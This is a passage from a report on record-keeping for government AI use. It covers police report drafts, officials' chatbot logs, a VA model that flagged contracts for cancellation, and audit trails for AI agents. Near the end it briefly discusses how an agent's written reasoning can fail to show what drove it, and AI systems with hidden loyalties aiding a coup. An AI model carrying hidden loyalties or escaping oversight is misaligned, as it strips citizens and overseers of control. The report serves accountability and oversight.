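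The saved draft also doesn't show which details came from the officer. Before the software writes the draft, officers can type or dictate extra details for it to include. Axon does not store those notes, and the log records only that the officer provided some. The law defines a first draft as the work of AI alone, but "threatening gesture" could have come from the officer's unsaved notes, so a lawyer could be wrong to assume that the software made it up. Agencies could fix this by keeping the notes with the draft.

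There is little public evidence about compliance. In October 2025 the Fresno police told KVPR that Draft One already produced the audit trail they needed. But they were still working with Axon on how to store first drafts, and their disclosure appeared only on the first page. No agency or auditor seems to have published a count of the California forces that now save first drafts.

Saved drafts could also help an auditor measure how much officers rely on the software. Axon plans to compare drafts with final reports so that the software can learn each agency's style. According to its *Detailed Description of Use Case*, Axon keeps an editing pattern only if the pattern appears in more than 60% of an agency's pairs of documents, and deletes the working files within six hours. An auditor could make the same comparison to count how often officers corrected a fact or changed nothing. The customised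 style rules are another reason to log versions, because the same recording could produce a different draft a month later.

Other places have stopped at disclosure or are still deciding. Utah requires a disclaimer and a signed accuracy check, according to EFF, and prosecutors in King County, Washington, have refused to accept any narrative written with AI. In November 2026, the county attorney's office in Maricopa County, Arizona, emailed police agencies about disclosing AI in their reports, according to *MCAO warns law enforcement about AI use in police narratives* (Grigg, 2026). San Diego's police banned AI-written reports earlier in 2026, then in July asked companies for information about tools to write them. The contract could be worth $500,000 to $3 million, according to *San Diego Police Department Is Weighing Using AI to Write Police Reports* (McWhinney, 2026). If San Diego buys a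 tool, state law will require it to keep the first drafts.

### How staff respond to the records

Draft One has optional settings meant to make officers read the reports they sign. One inserts absurd sentences, such as a claim that a spy ring turned out to be trained squirrels, which officers must delete before they can submit the report. Another requires them to change between 10% and 40% of the words. But moving words counts as changing them, so an officer in a hurry could meet the target by rearranging sentences, and the log would show heavy editing even though nobody had corrected the draft.

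*Accountability Capture* examines this kind of side effect. Three of its five authors, Cobbe, Norval and Singh, had earlier proposed decision provenance, so the criticism comes from people who want more records. The paper adapts the idea of "capture" from Philip Agre, who argued in 1993 that organisations reshape work so that computers can track it. Workers then adjust to the tracking. For example, when employers began counting badge swipes to enforce office attendance, some staff swiped in and went straight home.

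To test whether records kept for accountability have similar effects, the researchers recruited 400 people with software experience through the online platform Prolific. They then surveyed 100 who said they worked with or managed algorithmic systems. The respondents came from 21 countries and many industries, and most had five years' experience or less.

| Finding | Share of the 100 respondents |
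|---|---|
| Their organisation automatically records information about its system | 87% |
| It also keeps some records by hand | 47% |
| It uses records to monitor or improve staff performance | 47% |
| Staff changed their behaviour after record-keeping began | 22% |
| Staff tried to resist or evade it | 23% |
| The organisation must record things it would rather not | 16% |
| It has found problems in its records, such as missing details | 16% |

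Some respondents described colleagues who became less active or depressed, and one mentioned an "Orwellian feeling". Another reported that staff had altered large amounts of data to meet their performance targets and changed it back after the audit. A hash chain with an outside copy would reveal such changes if it covered the data, but it would not stop staff who avoid creating records.

But in the same study, 50 of the 58 respondents who said record-keeping had changed their organisation called the changes positive, and some described colleagues taking more care. The evidence is fairly weak in both directions, because the survey asked for people's impressions at one point in time. It also covered all kinds of records about algorithmic systems, mostly outside government. It can't show how often caseworkers would avoid a decision log, but it gives good reason to expect that some will.

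The researchers suggest that organisations could restrict the use of accountability records for monitoring staff. A benefits office could go further by choosing log entries that help a judge but reveal little about the official. A judge can learn a great deal from the text of the summary, which reveals almost nothing about the official. The time spent on each page reveals much more about the official but is of little use to a judge, since a document can sit open unread. It is also the entry a manager would find easiest to turn into a target, so the office could leave it out and lose little.

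## Officials' use of chatbots and AI agents

An office can log a tool that it set up for one job, such as summarising rent claims, but a general-purpose assistant like ChatGPT or Microsoft Copilot has no fixed job. In one morning an official might use it to fix a spreadsheet, soften an e-mail and summarise a claimant's evidence, and only the last of these affects anyone's rights.

### One product and thousands of uses

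Registers describe a system by its purpose, so general-purpose assistants fit them badly. If an authority writes one entry for the whole product, the stated purpose has to be something like "helps staff write and find information", which is accurate but doesn't help a claimant. Writing a separate entry for each use would take thousands of entries, and staff think of new uses every day. The US government took the first approach when it moved Copilot and similar products into a separate file of tick boxes.

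An AI use usually gets its own register entry only if somebody runs it as a project. The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) lists "Summarization of Clinical Data" among its 215 high-impact uses, according to GovExec (2026). If an employee pasted the same data into a chatbot, there would probably be no entry for it.

Eleven US agencies listed 32 uses of generative AI in 2023 and 282 in 2024, according to GAO's *Generative AI Use and Management at Federal Agencies* (2025). About 61% were for internal support, and more than half were still in planning or development.

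Those numbers are tiny compared with the number of people who now have an assistant. The US Defense Department opened GenAI.mil, a portal to commercial models such as Gemini, in December 2025. *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'* (Harper, 2026) reported that by September 2026, 1.7 million of the department's 3 million personnel had used the portal, and about 500,000 seemed to be using it nearly every day. A day later, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) reported a weekly figure higher than that 1.7 million total. The officials may have been counting different things.

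NHS England is giving Copilot to 505,000 staff after a pilot with 30,000, according to *Microsoft rolls out Copilot AI tools* (Hale, 2026). Japan's Digital Agency surveyed 6,439 officials about Gennai, the government's own AI service, and estimated that it saved them an average of 1.83 hours a week each, the news site 日本時事新聞 (2026) reports.

All these figures count people or hours, and none measures how often an assistant's output influenced a decision about somebody. Employers may not know which staff use which tools. In a 2025 survey of 1,265 British civil servants by the think tank Re:State, 30% said they used AI at work. Of those, 59% (about 18% of everyone surveyed) at least sometimes used tools that their department had not supplied (Hill 2026, *Why we need a Scaling State*).

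*Pentagon officials boast of using AI to generate Congress reports* (Hale, 2026) describes officials using GenAI.mil for documents that Congress relies on to oversee the Defense Department. The department is exempt from the federal AI inventory, so it doesn't have to list that use publicly.

For this kind of work, the nearest thing to a decision log is the chat history, which the products often save automatically.

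### A British minister's ChatGPT history

In early 2025 New Scientist asked Britain's technology department, DSIT, for the ChatGPT history of Peter Kyle, then the minister in charge. DSIT refused. Kyle's account mixed personal and official chats, and DSIT estimated that converting the file and picking out the official ones would cost more than £600, the limit above which a central department can refuse a freedom-of-information request. The magazine then asked for only the official chats and got them a month later. Someone still had to separate them from the personal ones, so the first estimate was probably too high.

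The release, DSIT's *Plain text copy of Peter Kyle's ChatGPT history* (2025), contains seven questions. Kyle asked which podcasts he should appear on and which had the most listeners. He asked twice what digital inclusion means, and wanted simple explanations of antimatter and "quantum". His only question close to policy was why small and medium-sized businesses were slow to adopt AI. ChatGPT gave ten possible reasons, including a lack of government support, and suggested remedies such as grants and training.

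The published text does not show whether the answer influenced anything. It has no dates, model version or indication of what Kyle did next. If he had asked about small businesses the day before approving a grant scheme, the date would have been more useful evidence than the answer. OpenAI's export includes a metadata file, which a later requester could try asking for.

The release surprised people because ministers' search histories had stayed private. The New World's *Will this stop politicians from using AI?* explains that a web search did not count as producing new information, whereas a chatbot's answer apparently does. A data expert thought the disclosure could set a precedent across government, according to City AM's *Tech secretary Peter Kyle asks ChatGPT about UK businesses, AI and podcasts*.

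The story had modest immediate effects. When someone asked for other ministers' chats, DSIT replied that none of its other ministers had used ChatGPT in an official capacity, a claim outsiders cannot easily check. The Scottish Government confirmed that it had sent officials and ministers no new guidance afterwards.

### Chat logs from Everett and Bellingham

Cities in Washington State made a much larger release. Reporters for the public broadcasters Cascade PBS and KNKX asked nearly a dozen cities for two years of ChatGPT logs and received thousands of pages. Everett and Bellingham responded fastest and most fully. In *Washington city officials are using ChatGPT for government work*, Sanford (2025) found that most of the chats were mundane, with staff debugging code or rewriting e-mails to sound friendlier, but that some contributed to official business.

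Everett's mayor, Cassie Franklin, sent a member of Congress a letter urging him to back a bill on police drones. ChatGPT wrote the entire letter from a three-sentence prompt by a member of her administration. The city had told staff since July 2024 to label AI-generated material that they released for public policy decisions, but neither the letter nor any other document that reporters reviewed had a label.

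The most instructive log covers public comments on Everett's long-term development plan. ChatGPT put 29 comments into a "high growth" category and summarised them as showing significant concern about rapid development. A staff member reread them and found that their overall tone favoured more housing. Without that check, planners could have been told the opposite of what residents thought. The log preserved both the mistake and the correction, neither of which appears in the finished plan. The council later approved sections of the plan that included large paragraphs of ChatGPT's text, and the published documents don't appear to contain factual errors.

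Both mayors defended the practice and said staff review everything. Franklin couldn't remember whether her staff had told her that AI wrote the drone letter, but was comfortable with it. Bellingham's mayor, Kim Lund, doubted labels would be necessary once AI was everywhere.

The request returned no chats from any elected official. Lund had used ChatGPT and Claude for work, but without logging in, so the services had saved no history for the city to release. She described that work as "transitory" and said she now logs in. Logs obtained this way therefore leave out anyone who, by choice or by accident, never created an account.

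One set of chats, from early 2025, led to an investigation. Bellingham was replacing its utility-billing software, and the logs show an employee asking ChatGPT to help tilt the bidding towards a preferred vendor, according to NWPB (2026). When KNKX (2026) reported on the case in January 2026, the city had not found the employee responsible for any wrongdoing. The purchase would probably have looked ordinary from the tender documents alone.

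### What officials have to keep

Archives and regulators have mostly applied existing rules to material from chatbots and AI agents. The main guidance documents are *Freedom of Information (FOI) and Artificial Intelligence*, from the ICO, Britain's information regulator; *Are Generative AI Interactions Public Records?* (2024), from Washington State Archives; *Information management for records created using Artificial Intelligence (AI) technologies*, from the National Archives of Australia; and *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials* (2026), from the US National Archives, for federal agencies.

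| Body | Which chats count | What the authority must do |
|---|---|---|
| UK regulator (ICO) | Work prompts and outputs that the authority holds | Search the tool when a request covers it; move official material into its own records system |
| Washington State Archives | Any exchange about public business, even on a personal account | Keep it as long as its content and function require |
| National Archives of Australia | Whatever would count without AI | Keep an AI-written report as long as any similar report |
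| US National Archives | Depends on how the agency used the material | Decide for itself; it can destroy some records once a later document exists |

The ICO also rules out one convenient excuse, because an authority cannot withhold an AI answer just because the answer is wrong.

Washington's rule is the broadest, but it leaves room for judgement about how long to keep records. The state has no retention schedule specific to generative AI, according to MRSC's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policies and Resources for Local Governments*, and Washington State Archives' *How Long Do Generative AI Records Need to Be Kept?* (2024) bases the period on what the record is for. Lund's "transitory" chats might legitimately have been kept for only a short time, but she alone decided that, and nobody can now look at them.

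Seattle avoids part of this problem by approving a generative AI product only if the city can retrieve and export every prompt and output, according to MRSC. In Everett and Bellingham, some logs end with staff asking ChatGPT how to export their chat history, probably because they had just received the reporters' request.

The US federal position is the loosest of the four. In August 2026, the National Archives sent agencies a memo that starts from the premise that using an AI platform does not by itself create a federal record. GovExec's *National Archives says agencies’ AI use does not automatically create federal records* (2026) reports that uses of commercial programs such as ChatGPT are probably not records either. That is a misreading, because the National Archives excludes only the software itself, and what staff do with it can still count as a record.

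Suppose an official at a federal agency pastes a claimant's evidence into a chatbot, reads the summary and refuses the claim. The agency relied on the summary in a decision, which the National Archives treats as one sign of a federal record. But text that exists only on a company's platform does not necessarily count as "received" by the agency until someone downloads or otherwise captures it. Even then, the summary may be an "intermediary" record, which an agency may destroy once it has created the document that the record was used to produce, in this case the refusal letter.

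An agency could reasonably decide to keep the summary, because its records policies must also protect the legal rights of the people it affects. Each agency makes that choice itself, but California's police must now keep the first AI drafts of their reports.

### The language model that flagged veterans' contracts

In March 2025 the VA used a language model to help choose contracts to cancel. An engineer from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) wrote the script that ran the model. According to GIJN, a network of investigative journalists, the model's prominent role went undisclosed until reporters obtained the code. A source gave ProPublica (2025) the script and the list of contracts it had flagged.

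The engineer, Sahil Lavingia, had no background in health care or government and finished the first version of the script on his second day. President Trump had given agencies 30 days to review their contracts, and the VA had about 76,000. The script made two passes over each contract. The model first extracted details such as the contract number and total value, then decided whether the contract was "munchable", Lavingia's word for one the VA could drop.

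On both passes the model was given only the first 10,000 characters, or roughly 2,500 words. ProPublica notes that OpenAI had models that could take in more than 50 times as much, but Lavingia had to use an older one the VA had already signed up for. He instructed it to spare contracts that directly supported patient care, but did not explain how the VA works or which contracts federal law requires.

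The results were poor. The model valued about 1,100 contracts at $34 million each, though some were worth as little as $35,000. It flagged internet service as too far removed from patients. For a contract to maintain the ceiling lifts that staff use to move patients, it returned "not found" in every field and still labelled the contract "munchable", on the grounds that nothing showed a link to clinical care.

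A 2026 model could read every contract in full, so these errors are a poor guide to what AI can do now. But a better model with the same instructions might well flag the internet service too. ProPublica also found that every revision made to the instructions in response to past errors was meant to catch contracts the model had failed to flag. Lavingia thought one passage probably followed a colleague's complaint that the script was not aggressive enough. The prompt therefore records policy choices that an inventory entry reading "reviews contracts" would have left out.

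Officials described the model's role as small. Lavingia said he only handed over a list, with the "munchable" contracts at the top, and that nobody cancelled a contract without human review. The VA's press secretary said contracting experts and senior staff reviewed each decision several times. But many people inside the department told ProPublica they could not see who made the final decisions.

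The list's influence on cancellations is hard to establish. The model flagged more than 2,000 contracts, and the VA said it had cancelled nearly 600 contracts in all. ProPublica identified at least two dozen flagged contracts that the VA had cancelled. If the VA had cancelled 600 of its 76,000 contracts at random, about 16 would have been on the list, so the two dozen alone are weak evidence of influence. Two dozen is also a minimum, because the VA would not give details of what it had cancelled. Some of the cancellations may be older than the script.

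The VA could largely settle whether AI influenced its contract cancellations by publishing the lists of flagged and cancelled contracts. If it had cancelled, for example, 10% of the flagged contracts and 0.5% of the rest, about 570 in total, then either the order in which contracts were listed influenced the reviewers or the reviewers independently favoured cancelling the same ones. The reviewers' notes should show which explanation is right.

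Senators Richard Blumenthal and Angus King asked the department's inspector general to investigate, ProPublica reported. Lavingia had already posted a version of the script online, with Elon Musk's approval, and contractors wrote to him asking why they had lost their work or how to avoid losing it. DOGE dismissed him after he talked to a magazine about the job.

### What a record of an agent needs

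Lavingia's script did the same two things to every contract, so the code and the list were enough to reconstruct what it did. But an AI agent chooses its own steps, and two runs on similar cases can differ. Defense Department staff had used GenAI.mil to build 100,000 agents by April 2026, less than five months after it opened. In September, the department's chief AI officer said it was looking at how to map agents' work, Harper reported.

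Suppose the benefits office gives the rent claim to an agent. A useful record would need the following, all invented here.

| Field | Entry | What it settles |
|---|---|---|
| Agent identity | Claims agent 12, run by the housing team for a named caseworker | Whether the caseworker or the agent acted |
| Permissions | May read claim files and message claimants; may not change a claim's status | Whether the agent went beyond its authority |
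| Model version | Version of the model, its instructions and its search tool | Whether the office can repeat the run |
| Action 1 | Searched the file for "landlord"; no results | Why the letter is missing from the summary |
| Action 2 | Messaged the claimant, asking for proof of address within three days | Whether she had a fair chance to reply |
| Action 3 | Wrote a summary stating that she had given no explanation | What the caseworker read |
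| Approving person | Caseworker approved the refusal | Who took responsibility, and for which step |

The agent missed the landlord's letter because it was a scanned image that the search could not read. An appeal judge who saw only the summary would blame the writing, although the error happened two steps earlier. The last row also shows that the caseworker approved the refusal but nobody approved the three-day deadline, which a single signature would not reveal.

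AI agents often work through a person's account, so an ordinary access log would attribute an agent's searches and messages to the caseworker. In *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) argue for shared systems that trace an action to a particular agent and its user, and for ways to report incidents and undo what an agent has done. In *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, South, Marro and colleagues (2025) propose extending existing login standards so that an agent carries a credential showing whom it acts for and what that person has allowed.

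The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) makes clear that an agent's written reasoning is an incomplete record of what drove its output, so saving that reasoning would not replace a log of the agent's actions. The platform should write this log, so that it does not depend on the agent's account of its own work.

Record-keeping rules do not yet account for AI agents. The US National Archives memo covers five common uses of AI, in which staff ask questions or have a model summarise, draft, transcribe or revise. None involves a system that takes actions. The National Archives also advises that an audit trail becomes a federal record only when the agency uses it, for instance in an investigation. That is defensible for a chatbot, but an agent's audit trail may be the only evidence of why a claimant received a message, and the agency might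 delete it before the claimant complains.

No government appears to require its offices to register each AI agent. Singapore's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) recommends giving agents identities and limited permissions, but it is voluntary. The US inventory counts purposes rather than individual agents, so a thousand agents serving the same purpose could share one entry. It also no longer records whether a system can act without direct human involvement.

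Listing all 100,000 Pentagon agents would waste effort if most of them format documents. A register could instead include every agent with permission to contact the public, change an official record or spend money. Offices already have to set those permissions, so software could compile much of the list.

### Records as a baseline for more capable systems

Some researchers want records like these to track how AI changes the relationship between states and citizens, beyond its effects on individual claimants. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that states serve their citizens partly because they need them as taxpayers, workers, soldiers and officials. If AI does more of that work, states will need their citizens less and face less pressure to listen to them. This can happen without any single step looking alarming, so the paper recommends measuring the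 change, including AI's role in legal processes and policy-making.

A register that keeps its old entries could supply part of that measurement, and decision logs could supply more. Suppose a benefits office finds that its officials rejected 12% of an AI system's recommendations in 2027 and 2% in 2032. The system may have improved, or the officials may have stopped checking its recommendations. The office could find out which by having staff decide a sample of claims without the system, but it would only think to do so if it had the 2027 figure.

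Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) warn in *AI-Enabled Coups* that AI could make a sudden seizure of power easier. Anyone who tries this today needs many people to cooperate, and some of them refuse. AI systems that replace soldiers and officials could remove that check, particularly if the systems are loyal to one leader or contain hidden loyalties. For this danger, a useful record shows who can instruct a system, who can change its permissions and who has done so recently.

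Sceptics of registers can find a good deal of evidence in the registers themselves. California's agencies reported no high-risk systems while the state was scoring prisoners, so a legislator who trusted that list would have been worse informed than one who had never seen it. Cath and Jansen's charge of "ethics theater" becomes stronger if AI systems become more powerful, because a reassuring list could delay decisions about whether to use them at all.

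Annual inventories can also be too slow. One taken when GenAI.mil opened would have contained none of the 100,000 agents that staff built before the next was due. This is a weakness of lists that officials fill in by hand. It is much less of a problem for automatic logs, which grow at the same rate as the activity they record, although somebody still has to read them.

The hardest objection is that a government that wanted to misuse AI would control its own register and could falsify it. Tamper-evident logs with copies held outside the office would make that harder, but only for events that somebody logged. Military and intelligence uses matter most to the argument about seizing power, and the US inventory exempts both. Governments won't publish a full list of those systems, partly for good reasons, but they could show one to a legislative committee or a court. The EU database's restricted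 section for police and border systems, open only to regulators, is a partial model.
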